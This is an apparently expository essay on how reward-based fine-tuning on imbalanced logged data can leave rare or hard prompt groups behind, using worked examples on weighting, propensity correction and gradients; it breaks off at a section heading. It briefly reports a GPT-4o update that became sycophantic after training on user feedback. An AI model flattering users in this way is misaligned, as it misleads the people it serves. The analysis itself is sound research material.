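# Performance gaps between prompt groups after reward-based fine-tuning on imbalanced logged data

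## Logged rewards, prompt groups and what an average hides

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already generate text or pictures. In reward-based fine-tuning, the model responds to a prompt, and a person, an answer-checking program or a second model that imitates human judgement gives the response a score, called the reward. The model can learn from these scores without being shown correct answers to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, in which the company rates the model's responses and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

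The update changes the policy, which is the model's probability distribution over responses to each prompt. If an image model is asked for a green dog a hundred times, it draws a hundred different pictures, perhaps including some of brown dogs. Training makes the rewarded pictures more likely.

Developers can also store prompts, responses and rewards and train on them later. Such a log is a fixed set of records (x, y, r), where r is the reward that response y to prompt x received. The model that produced the responses is called the logging policy. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a log in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They wrote about 2,700 prompts such as "two blue dogs in the forest", generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image model, and had people mark each image good or bad. Stable Diffusion is the logging policy, and the reward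 is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. When rewards are only 0 or 1, a prompt's success rate is the probability that one sampled response earns a reward of 1. Lee and colleagues trained a second model to predict the marks, then improved Stable Diffusion by reward-weighted fine-tuning, which is supervised training that weights each stored response in proportion to its reward.

A log holds rewards only for responses that the logging policy generated. If all sixty images logged for the prompt "five wolves" show three or four wolves, the log contains no correct example for the model to learn from.

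### Why developers train on logs

Offline training uses only the fixed log, while online training samples and scores new responses as the policy changes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place the two at opposite ends of a range, based on how often the copy of the model that generates responses receives the newest weights. In fully online training it receives them after every update, and in offline training it never does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and to 58.7% with online training. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an online method that samples a set of responses to one prompt and scores each against the others, reached 58.1%.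 The "group" in its name refers to that set of responses, not to a group of prompts.

So offline training scored about five points lower here. Developers accept that sort of loss for several reasons, and the most obvious is that offline training takes fewer resources, because a log only has to be collected once. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* that an online method must sample new responses after every update and have a way to score whatever the model generates.

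Safety is another. A hospital can't let a half-trained policy experiment on patients to see what earns reward, and Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, give medical treatment as a case where new interaction data may be "costly, risky, or infeasible" to collect. One way round this is to simulate the users. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, rejected that route because good simulators are expensive and policies trained on them often fail with real people. They used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, and a model trained by their method went into a live medical service. (Their case is a hybrid: the conversations stayed fixed, but the model tried out new questions against them during training.)

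Developers may also want to learn from the people who use the product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators following a guideline may not share everyday users' priorities. At Meta, they trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users leave on chatbot messages, and the policy that put the most weight on this model received 28% more hearts in a live test. Training on user feedback also has risks. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The update was noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thinks the user feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy.

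A model can be trained on real user feedback without first collecting it in a log. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its code-suggestion model online from what users accept and reject. But that model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users can accept or reject a suggestion with a keystroke. Few products have both that much traffic and such easy feedback. Cursor says most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers.

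### Rare prompts and hard prompts

A prompt group is a set of prompts that share a feature, such as language, topic, type of image or difficulty. In chatbot logs, language groups differ greatly in size. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly. English made up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%, and none of the other 93 languages reached 3%. In *WildChat* (2024), an older log of about a million ChatGPT conversations, English accounted for 53% of turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. The ranking below English depends on where the log came from, but prompts in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, form a tiny group in both.

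For images, take prompts that ask for an exact number of objects. These remain difficult in late 2026. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five open models and found that all of them follow small numbers, from two to eight. Asked for 12 to 30 objects, the models drew the exact count in 0% to 21% of images. Commercial systems have the same trouble: Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, found precision dropping sharply with the requested number in all nine systems they tried, five of them commercial. Even a method built specially for counting fell from 0.69 on requests of up to 25 objects to 0.49 on requests of 26 to 50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. (Above 50 the scores are lower still, though there human counters also stop agreeing with one another.)

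Rarity and difficulty are easy to run together, because the standard example of a neglected group, a language with little presence on the web, tends to have both. They are separate facts. A group is rare if it makes up a small share of the prompts in the log. It is hard if the policy has a low success rate on it. The image log of Lee and colleagues shows how far apart the two can come:

| Type of prompt | Share of logged images | Images marked good |
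|---|---|---|
| Background ("a dog on the moon") | 8.7% | 66.9% |
| Colour ("a green colored dog") | 12.6% | 70.4% |
| Count ("five dogs") | 23.5% | 34.4% |
| Combination of these | 55.1% | 35.8% |

The smallest group is one of the two easy ones, and the largest group is hard. The shares reflect how the researchers built the set and don't measure what users ask for, but a training method has access only to the shares in the log.

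Questions about Nigeria asked in Yoruba are both rare and hard. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that leading models answered questions about Nigerian statistics most accurately in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, and least accurately in Yoruba. This order matches how much of each language is on the web. The facts were hard in every language, with GPT-5.6 scoring between 22% and 31%. Each language had 100 questions, so a difference of a few points for a single model means little, and the ordering across models is better evidence. By contrast, simple everyday questions in English are neither rare nor hard.

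A rare language need not be hard, because difficulty depends on the model, the task and the reward. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on a broad knowledge test as a percentage of its own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% in Yoruba and 99.2% in Swahili, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0% and 94.0%. The gaps can be larger on other tasks. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports judges' scores for text that models translated through a chain of languages and back. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on chains of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on chains of poorly resourced ones, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

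A prompt group can earn little reward for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a heart, and that the hearts clustered in a few areas such as personal writing, recommendations and emotional companionship, so a correct answer to a tax question may never get one. Their reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward being refused.

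Prompt groups also differ from groups of people who want different answers. Suppose two users type the same request for a poem, and one likes rhyme while the other hates it. No response satisfies both, and the model cannot tell from the prompt which user is asking. Averaging over such users favours the more common taste. An English prompt and a Yoruba prompt, by contrast, are visibly different inputs, so a flexible enough policy could in principle answer each as well as possible without doing worse on the other. Mukherjee and colleagues assume something close to this in one of their proofs, reasoning that a large language model conditions its behaviour on the prompt. If one prompt group falls behind, then, the cause need not be a conflict over what counts as a good answer. The simple prompts used by Lee and colleagues avoid that conflict, since anyone can check whether a dog is green. Lee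 and colleagues suggest that artistic or open-ended prompts, where raters' tastes matter, would need richer feedback than good or bad.

### What the average measures

Expected reward is the reward averaged over prompts, as often as they occur, and over the policy's responses. Split the prompts into groups that don't overlap, and write w for a group's share of prompts and V for the policy's mean reward within it. With two groups A and B,

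expected reward = w(A) × V(A) + w(B) × V(B),

and further groups add further terms. V(A) and V(B) are the group mean rewards. The worst-group reward is the smallest of them. The gap is the difference between two group means, or between the best and the worst if there are more than two.

Now let group A hold 90% of the prompts and group B 10%. Training changes their mean rewards as follows.

| | Before | After |
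|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% of prompts) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Group B (10% of prompts) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected reward | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Worst-group reward | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The average improved by 0.08 even though group B lost a third of its reward, because each point that A gains offsets up to nine points lost by B. Even if B's reward had dropped to zero, the average would still have risen to 0.72. If the two groups had been the same size, the same changes would have left the average unchanged at 0.50. A developer who looks only at expected reward cannot tell this run from one in which both groups gained 0.08.

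Published results often report only the average. Lee and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the mean score on 120 test prompts from 0.43 to 0.79, as measured by their own reward model. We can't tell from the mean whether the counting prompts, which started far behind the colour prompts, improved as much.

The other two measures have weaknesses too. The gap shrinks if the better-off group gets worse, which helps nobody, and Guo and colleagues warn that a method which penalises the gap too strongly can end up training against the leading group's reward. Worst-group reward avoids this problem but ignores every other group. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, targets it by raising the weight of groups with high loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) motivates group DRO by noting that average loss "can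 be dominated by high-frequency and/or easy instances". A group mean is also an average, so it can hide differences within the group, such as between "two dogs" and "thirty dogs" in a single counting group.

### Three meanings of "hurt"

The claim that training hurts a group can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strongest claim is an *absolute loss*, where the group's mean reward ends below where it started, as B's did above. A weaker claim is a *smaller gain*. If B had risen from 0.30 to 0.35 while A rose from 0.70 to 0.80, B would have improved, but the gap would still have grown from 0.40 to 0.45. The last is a *shortfall against balanced training*, where the group ends below the reward it would have reached if the same model had been trained by the same method for the same time with every group weighted equally. If balanced training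 would have taken B to 0.50, then ending at 0.35 is a shortfall of 0.15. If B had instead risen to 0.45, it would have gained more than A and still had a shortfall. B might also gain less than A under any weighting, because the log contains nothing useful about B.

Lanchantin and colleagues report measurements for two of these. When they trained their model only on chat prompts, its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but mathematics suffered an absolute loss, with MATH500 accuracy falling from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained only on mathematics, chat had no absolute loss. Its score rose from 27.8 to 34.9, but that was about 22 points below the 57.1 reached by training on both kinds of prompt. The results can't clearly show whether one group had a smaller gain than the other, because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other. The case is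 also extreme because the training was online, the neglected group was missing altogether from the chosen prompts, and chat and mathematics had different kinds of reward. The mixed run was only roughly balanced, with 100,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 chat prompts.

A shortfall is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a second training run that most developers never do. A shortfall alone also doesn't justify balancing, which may reduce performance for the large group.

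### What different evidence can establish

Under stated assumptions, a derivation can show whether an update raises or lowers performance on a small or difficult group. It can't determine the size of the effect in a large network, where training on English may also improve performance in Yoruba, so measuring that requires experiments. Researchers can isolate the effect of rarity by training the same model several times and changing only a group's share of the data. The run with equal shares is the baseline for measuring any shortfall. Difficulty is harder to isolate because researchers can't make a prompt harder without changing either the prompt or the model, and hard prompts usually differ from easy ones in other ways.

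An advantage of studying deployed systems is that the users and the group proportions are real. Guo and colleagues found that optimising the timing of prescription reminders from logged data widened the gap between women and men. But a company typically changes many things at once and keeps no balanced run for comparison, so it is easier to document a loss or a growing gap than to explain it. Audits of reward scores test a more basic assumption, that the same score means the same quality in every group. If a reward model underrates good answers in Yoruba, the group mean, the gap and the worst-group reward are all wrong.

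A prompt group may lag because it carries little weight in the average. Experiments that change the weights or the objective come closest to testing this explanation. If it is right, raising the group's weight should raise its reward. If the reward doesn't improve, the cause is probably something else, perhaps that the log never contained a good response to those prompts.

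## Theory: why rare groups count for little

Training on expected reward follows its gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Because expected reward is a weighted sum over groups, the gradient is one too:

gradient of expected reward = w(A) × gradient of V(A) + w(B) × gradient of V(B)

With shares w of 90% for group A and 10% for group B, a gain in A's mean reward V counts nine times as much as the same gain in B's, but these weights alone don't imply that B's performance must suffer.

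### When rarity does no harm

Suppose the policy is a table with a separate row of response probabilities for each prompt, so changing one row doesn't affect the others. The best such policy gives the best response to each prompt a probability of 1. Multiplying a row's rewards by 0.9 or 0.1 doesn't change which response is best. So the policy with the highest expected reward overall also has the highest expected reward in every group, and balanced training would produce the same policy.

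Mukherjee and colleagues prove a version of this in their paper's second lemma. They want to replace each reward r with a standardised reward, (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ can differ from prompt to prompt. Dividing by a different σ for each prompt gives the prompts different weights. This doesn't change the best policy, provided that a single policy maximises the mean reward on every prompt at once. Such a policy makes every term of the sum as large as possible, so it also maximises the sum under any other positive weights. Mukherjee and colleagues expect large language models to meet this condition or nearly meet it.

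That claim is about the policies a model can represent. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one, and a rare group can still do worse if training is short, prompts share parameters or the log is too small.

Short training can hurt a rare group even when the policy is a table with a separate row for each prompt. Take two prompts with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1. Each has one right and one wrong answer, the policy starts with a 50% success rate on both, and training takes small gradient steps on expected reward. At the same success rate, the rare prompt's row moves one-ninth as far per step as the common prompt's. When the common prompt reaches 90%, the rare one is at 59%. With equal weights, both would have been at 82%, so the rare prompt has a shortfall of 23 points. It has no absolute loss, because its success rate still rose from 50%, and it also reaches 90% if training runs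 nine times as long.

Developers mostly use adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each parameter. This rescaling would shrink the difference between common and rare prompts in a tabular model, where each prompt has its own parameters. But in a neural network, many prompts share each parameter, and the common prompts dominate its gradient.

Sharing a network also lets one group's progress undo another's. *Ray Interference* (2019) describes how, in reinforcement learning, parts of an objective can hold one another back when they share a neural network, but not when the learner uses a table. The long plateaus in that work also require the policy to generate its own future training data, so that a part of the objective that is doing badly also learns slowly. In offline training, the policy does not generate its own data, but interference can still occur.

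### What reward-weighted fine-tuning fits

So far we have assumed that the policy is trained to maximise expected reward directly. Training on logged data usually maximises a different objective, which changes how much each group counts.

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the logging policy. The log holds responses drawn from π₀, whereas expected reward concerns responses drawn from π. The standard correction multiplies each logged reward by the ratio u = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), called a propensity weight. A response that the new policy gives twice as often as the logging policy did counts double. With an unlimited log,

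expected reward = average over the log of (u × r).

These ratios can become very large, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace u with something tamer. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, where log is the natural logarithm, and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. If no reward is negative, multiplying both sides by r keeps the inequality:

expected reward ≥ average over the log of (r × (1 + log u)) = average over the log of (r × log π(y|x)) + a constant.

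The constant contains the terms that don't involve π. Maximising the right-hand side means raising the log-probability of the logged responses, each weighted by its reward. This is reward-weighted fine-tuning, and Mukherjee and colleagues call their version ReFit.

At the start of training the policy is usually the logging policy, so u = 1 everywhere. The two sides are equal there and have the same slope, so the first training step is the same for both objectives. Afterwards they diverge. If the policy makes a rewarded response ten times as likely, that response's contribution is multiplied by 10 in expected reward but by only 3.3 in the substitute. If the response's probability falls to zero, expected reward loses only what the response had contributed, while the substitute falls without limit because log u does. Maximizing the substitute therefore keeps the probability of every rewarded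 response above zero.

The inequality guarantees that if training raises the reward-weighted objective above its starting value, expected reward has risen too. The same argument applies within a single group, so if a group's own part of the objective rises, its expected reward has also risen. But the total can rise while one group's part falls, and the guarantee then doesn't cover that group.

To see how the groups compete, take one prompt and let m be the mean reward that the logging policy earns on it. Define a target distribution over responses:

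target(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × r(x, y) / m(x)

The target keeps the logging policy's responses but shifts probability towards the better rewarded ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is simply the logging policy restricted to its successes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, show for a single decision that the reward-weighted gradient equals m times a pull towards this target. Adding up over prompts brings in their frequencies:

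reward-weighted objective = a constant − the sum over prompts of (frequency × m × misfit)

The misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the policy, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Each prompt's misfit is weighted by the prompt's frequency times its mean logged reward. A group's total weight is therefore its share of prompts times its mean logged reward.

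*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives the same weight in a different way. It studies "success conditioning", in which a model imitates only the runs that succeeded, and proves that this method solves an optimisation problem that weights each situation by how often it occurs in successful runs. A prompt's weight is therefore its frequency times its success rate.

For example, if group A holds 90% of the prompts with a mean reward of 0.8, and group B holds 10% with a mean reward of 0.2, their weights are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 97.3% and 2.7% of the total. A's weight is 36 times B's, with a factor of 9 from B's rarity and a factor of 4 from its difficulty. B's share of the total would be 10% if it were as easy as A but still rare, and 20% if it were as common as A but still hard.

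A small weight does no harm if the policy can match every target. Under the target, the mean reward on a prompt is m + v/m, where v is the variance of the logged rewards, so it is never below m. Russo proves the corresponding result for runs of many steps, which is that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate from any situation. A group's performance can therefore fall in absolute terms only if the policy misses some targets. When the policy can't match them all, the weights determine how much each miss adds to the training loss.

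But the gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, a policy chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The target gives the better action a probability of 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005% and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Performance will barely improve on a group whose logged responses all earn similar rewards, whatever the group's size.

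### The weight and the first gradient step

B's share of the first gradient step can be larger than its weight of 2.7%. Suppose each group consists of one prompt with one good and one bad response, rewards are 0 or 1, and the policy is a table with one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds of the good response. The gradient for a prompt is its weight times the difference between the policy's success rate and the target's, which is 100%. At the start, this is 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 for A and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for B, so B supplies 10% of the first step. B's low success rate reduces its weight but also leaves it further from its target, and in this example the two effects cancel.

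The 2.7% appears later. When B has climbed to 80%, where A began, its gradient is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, one thirty-sixth of what A's was at the same point. The weights match the shares of the gradient when both groups are equally far from their targets. They also govern the final compromise when shared parameters prevent the policy from reaching both. (At success rates near zero the gradient itself nearly vanishes, which is a separate problem.)

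### Adding a constant to the rewards

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the problem unchanged for expected reward. All policies gain equally, so their ranking stays as it was. Reward-weighted fine-tuning is sensitive to the constant, because it changes both the weights and the targets. With a constant c, a group's weight becomes its share times (mean reward + c). For the two groups above, with rewards of 0 and 1:

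| Constant added | Weight of group B | Target success rate, group A | Target success rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 89% | 33% |
| 9 | 9.4% | 82% | 22% |

As the constant grows, B's weight approaches its 10% share of prompts, but this doesn't help B because the targets move back towards the logging policy. When failures earn 9 and successes earn 10, the model learns to imitate nearly everything in the log, and B's target is barely above its original 20%. A developer who scores responses from 1 to 10 would get a different model from one who scores them from 0 to 9, even if their judgements were the same.

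Other researchers have found uses for this pull towards the logging policy. A baseline is a number that a training method subtracts from each reward, so lowering it is the same as adding a constant to every reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, show that lowering the baseline adds a term that rewards imitating the logging policy. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, meaning caution about responses that the log barely covers. This pessimism helps prevent absolute losses but makes gains smaller.

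Mukherjee and colleagues' second method, SWiFt, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. An easy prompt then no longer outweighs a hard one merely because its rewards are higher. A prompt's frequency still counts in full, since one that appears nine times as often contributes nine times as many records.

Across six question-answering datasets, each run in two modes, SWiFt had the best accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, and ReFit was among the best two methods in 9. The biggest difference was on MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues, where SWiFt answered 19% correctly and ReFit 9%. Yet the judge model whose scores served as the reward gave ReFit the higher overall score on that dataset, 2.38 against 1.88 out of 10. These results are averages over each dataset, so they can't show whether SWiFt helps rare or hard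 prompts within a dataset.

Subtracting the mean has a cost, which is that below-average responses get negative weights. The inequality that justified reward-weighted fine-tuning needs rewards of zero or more, so the guarantee lapses. The target disappears as well, because the objective keeps improving as the policy pushes a disliked response towards zero probability. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and a logging policy that chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Subtracting the mean of 0.58 and weighting by frequency gives the second action a pull of 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 and the best one only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. Continued training on that log converges on the second-best action. Without the subtraction, reward-weighted fine-tuning would have settled at 83% for the second action and 17% for the best. (The rare thing here is a good response to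 a single prompt, and the prompt itself may be common.)

Negative weights can also directly make good responses less likely. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained offline on mathematics solutions, with a reward of +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. Correct and incorrect solutions share many steps and symbols, so training that made incorrect solutions less likely also made correct ones less likely. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly. The paper's remedy weakens the updates from incorrect solutions before those updates grow too large. It raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model across seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. With rewards of +1 and −1, most of the weights for a prompt group with a low success rate are negative,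 because most of its logged responses are failures.

### How a group can end below its start

A rare group's reward can fall in absolute terms, for example in the extreme case where the model can't tell two groups apart. Suppose group A, with 90% of the prompts, earns a reward of 1 for a terse answer and 0 for a long one, and group B, with 10%, earns the reverse. The model has a single probability p of answering tersely, which starts at 50%.

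Expected reward is 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Reward-weighted fine-tuning instead maximises 0.45 × log p + 0.05 × log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9. The coefficients are 0.45 and 0.05 because half of each group's logged answers had the right style.

| | Terse answers | Reward, group A | Reward, group B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
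| After reward-weighted fine-tuning | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| After expected-reward training | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Both methods improve the average but leave group B worse off than before fine-tuning. This happens because B is the smaller group; with equal shares, reward-weighted fine-tuning would have kept it at 50%. B doesn't fall to zero under reward-weighted fine-tuning because the objective keeps the probability of every rewarded response above zero, so the policy ends up matching the proportions of rewarded answers in the log.

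This protection weakens if the developer repeatedly collects a new log from the trained policy and trains on it. Each round multiplies the odds of a terse answer by nine, from 9 to 1 after the first round to 81 to 1 and then 729 to 1. After three rounds, B's reward is about 0.001. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for a broad class of problems that repeatedly imitating successes converges to the best policy among the actions that the initial policy could take. Here, that policy always gives terse answers. So training on one fixed log can leave a minority group with a higher reward than training on fresh samples, though the average reward is lower.

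Models can usually distinguish real prompt groups, but performance on B can fall for a while even then. Suppose the log-odds of a terse answer are the sum of two numbers, one shared by all prompts and one specific to the prompt's group. The model can now learn to be terse with A and long-winded with B. Suppose also that training again starts with terse and long-winded answers equally likely, and takes small steps to increase expected reward, with the same step size for all the numbers.

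At first, A pushes the shared number towards terse answers with a strength proportional to 0.9, while B pushes it towards long answers with a strength proportional to 0.1. B's own number also moves towards long answers, equally weakly. The shared number's movement outweighs this, so B's success rate falls from 50% to about 28%. By then A's success rate has reached about 95% and has little room to improve, so A's push fades and B begins to recover. B gets back to 50% after roughly three and a half times as many steps as it took to reach its lowest point, and continues towards 100%.

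A developer who stopped when A reached 95% would find a large absolute loss in B, and might wrongly conclude that the model could not serve both groups. In this setup, any group with less than a third of the prompts gets worse at first, while with equal shares both groups improve from the start. The example is harsh in that it gives the groups exactly opposite needs. If both had needed terse answers, training on A's prompts would have moved the shared number in the direction B needed, and B would have improved faster than it could on its own. Whether sharing helps or hurts a rare group depends on how much the groups' needs agree.

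### What propensity weights correct

Propensity weights seem a natural way to correct for an imbalanced log. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes how to train with them on the logs of systems such as search engines and advertising platforms. The system records the probability of each response when it gives it. One can then estimate how a different policy would have done by multiplying each logged reward by its weight u and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased as long as the logging policy could have given every response that the new policy might give.

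The ratio u compares two policies on the same prompt, so it corrects for how likely the logging policy was to produce each response but doesn't change the mix of prompts. If 1% of the records are in Yoruba, they also make up about 1% of the records in the corrected average.

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, treat the two corrections separately. They multiply each reward by the response ratio and by a prompt ratio, which is the prompt's frequency in the population of interest divided by its frequency in the log. Their motivating case is a medical trial whose patients differ from the people who will later receive the treatment. The experimenters know exactly how they assigned treatments, but they still have to estimate how the two populations differ. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General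 Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) also separates a shift in policy from a shift in context, which is this literature's term for the prompt.

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a log come from group A and 10% from group B, and the model will serve a population split evenly between them. The prompt ratio is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for B. Weighting by these ratios restores B's influence but also magnifies its noise. The formula that Kato and colleagues derive for the best achievable precision squares the ratios. If individual rewards are equally noisy in both groups, B contributes nine times as much noise as A, because the estimate for half the population comes from a tenth of the data.

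The prompt ratio doesn't necessarily give groups equal weight. If real users are split 90 to 10, as in the logged data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and B keeps its weight of 10%. Raising B's weight further, as group DRO can, changes the objective.

### Noise in the weights

Propensity weights are meant to correct for differences between the logging policy and the new policy, but they become unreliable when those differences are large. If the logging policy gave a response 1% of the time and the new policy gives it 80% of the time, each logged copy of that response gets a weight of 80. The effects of such large weights can average out in a group with thousands of records, but in a small group one record can determine the result.

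Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the variance has no upper limit and describe the usual fix of capping the ratio, which reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 10, a response that the logging policy gave 2% of the time is weighted as if the new policy gave it at most 20% of the time, even if the new policy gives it more often. This limits learning on prompts where good responses were rare in the log. Their own method penalises the variance of the estimate, so it favours policies whose performance can be estimated with confidence from the log.

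They also find that the constant added to the rewards matters. If every reward is zero or negative, a policy gets the best possible score by never giving any of the logged responses, because it then receives no penalties. They avoid this by shifting the rewards so that the worst outcome counts as zero.

The ratios are more extreme for text because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each token of a 200-token response, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Cao and colleagues note that the variance typically grows exponentially with length, which makes whole-response weights impractical for language models. Developers therefore tend to use a separate ratio for each token, which is more stable but gives a biased estimate.

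Even these token ratios may have little effect. Yao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with data from older versions of the policy. Removing the ratios from a GRPO-style method made almost no difference, while removing the limit on how far each update could move the policy led to collapse. That result concerns average reward on one kind of task, but it gives little reason to expect propensity weights to help a rare group in practice.

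### Too few records

All the formulas so far assume an unlimited log. A real log is finite, so a group's share of prompts also determines how many records it has, and a small group may contain no successes to learn from.

Suppose a log has 1,000 records, 100 of them from group B, and each group B response independently has a 2% chance of success. The chance that B's records contain no successes is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and the chance that they contain exactly one is about 27%. If group A also had a 2% success rate, its 900 records would contain no successes in only about one in 80 million logs. B would need about 230 records to reduce its chance of having no successes to below 1%.

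If the log contains no successes for B, B's weight in reward-weighted fine-tuning is exactly zero. The objective then doesn't depend on the model's behaviour on B, which changes only as a side effect of training the shared parameters on other prompts. If the log contains a single success, the target for that prompt is that exact response, including any mistakes the reward failed to catch. Multiplying B's weight by ten fixes neither problem, because a weight of zero stays at zero and repeating a single response adds no information.

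Online training can find successes that are missing from the log, but at a 2% success rate it needs about 50 samples for each success, and it draws rare prompts less often than common ones.

Too little data can also distort the reward itself. Many developers train a reward model on human comparisons between pairs of responses. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces this to a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses among three fixed options called arms. The first arm has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between arms 1 and 2, but only one between arms 1 and 3. In the standard model of noisy human judgments, people prefer arm 1 to arm 3 with a probability of 0.73.

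So the single comparison favours arm 3 with probability 0.27. Standard training fits the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable, so it rates an arm that won its only comparison infinitely far above its opponent. In that case, a policy that maximises the learned reward will always choose arm 3, whose true reward is zero, regardless of the thousand comparisons between the other two arms.

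The failure depends on the imbalance. If each comparison's share of the data stays fixed, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones as the data grow. But if the rare comparison gets rarer as the data grow, so that it is expected to appear about once in a dataset of any size, more data don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which the reward model's error is arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. With more arms, that probability can approach 1.

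The arms in this example are responses, but the same thing could happen to a prompt group that supplies only a handful of comparisons to a reward model trained mostly on other groups. Sharing parameters might reduce the error if preferences about English answers predict preferences about Yoruba ones, or it might replace the noise with English preferences.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy gradually replaces the recorded verdicts with the reward model's current predictions. The model still learns the true win rates for pairs that are compared often enough, while pairs compared only once or twice have little effect on it. This stops a response from being rated best because of one or two lucky comparisons, but a good response also gains almost nothing from a single correct comparison.

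## Theory: why hard prompts give little signal

A prompt group can fall behind without being rare. Suppose a prompt appears as often as any other, but the policy answers it correctly only 2% of the time. Training on expected reward will barely change the policy's answers to that prompt at first, because language models use the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities.

### One prompt with two outcomes

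Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Give success a score of θ and failure a score of 0. The success rate is then

p = e^θ / (e^θ + 1)

and θ is the log-odds of success. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward on this prompt is p itself, and its gradient is

e^θ / (e^θ + 1)² = p × (1 − p),

since e^θ / (e^θ + 1) is p and 1 / (e^θ + 1) is 1 − p. The gradient is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, which is its maximum, and 0.0196 at 2%, about a thirteenth as much.

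When training estimates the gradient from samples, the factor p is the fraction of samples that succeed, and the factor 1 − p is how much each success raises the log-odds. On a hard prompt each success has a large effect, but there are hardly any successes. At a success rate of 98% the gradient is 0.0196, the same as at 2%. Nearly every sample succeeds, but each success has little effect. The small gradient does no harm on the easy prompt, which has only two percentage points left to gain, whereas the hard prompt has 98.

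Accuracy on easy prompts could still fall if nothing in training maintains it. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with sixteen responses per prompt. On prompts where all sixteen had been correct, accuracy averaged about 95% one training step later. They attribute the fall to drift caused by updates from other prompts. Some of the fall is probably due to chance, because a prompt with a true success rate of 95% yields sixteen correct responses 44% of the time.

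### Three objectives compared

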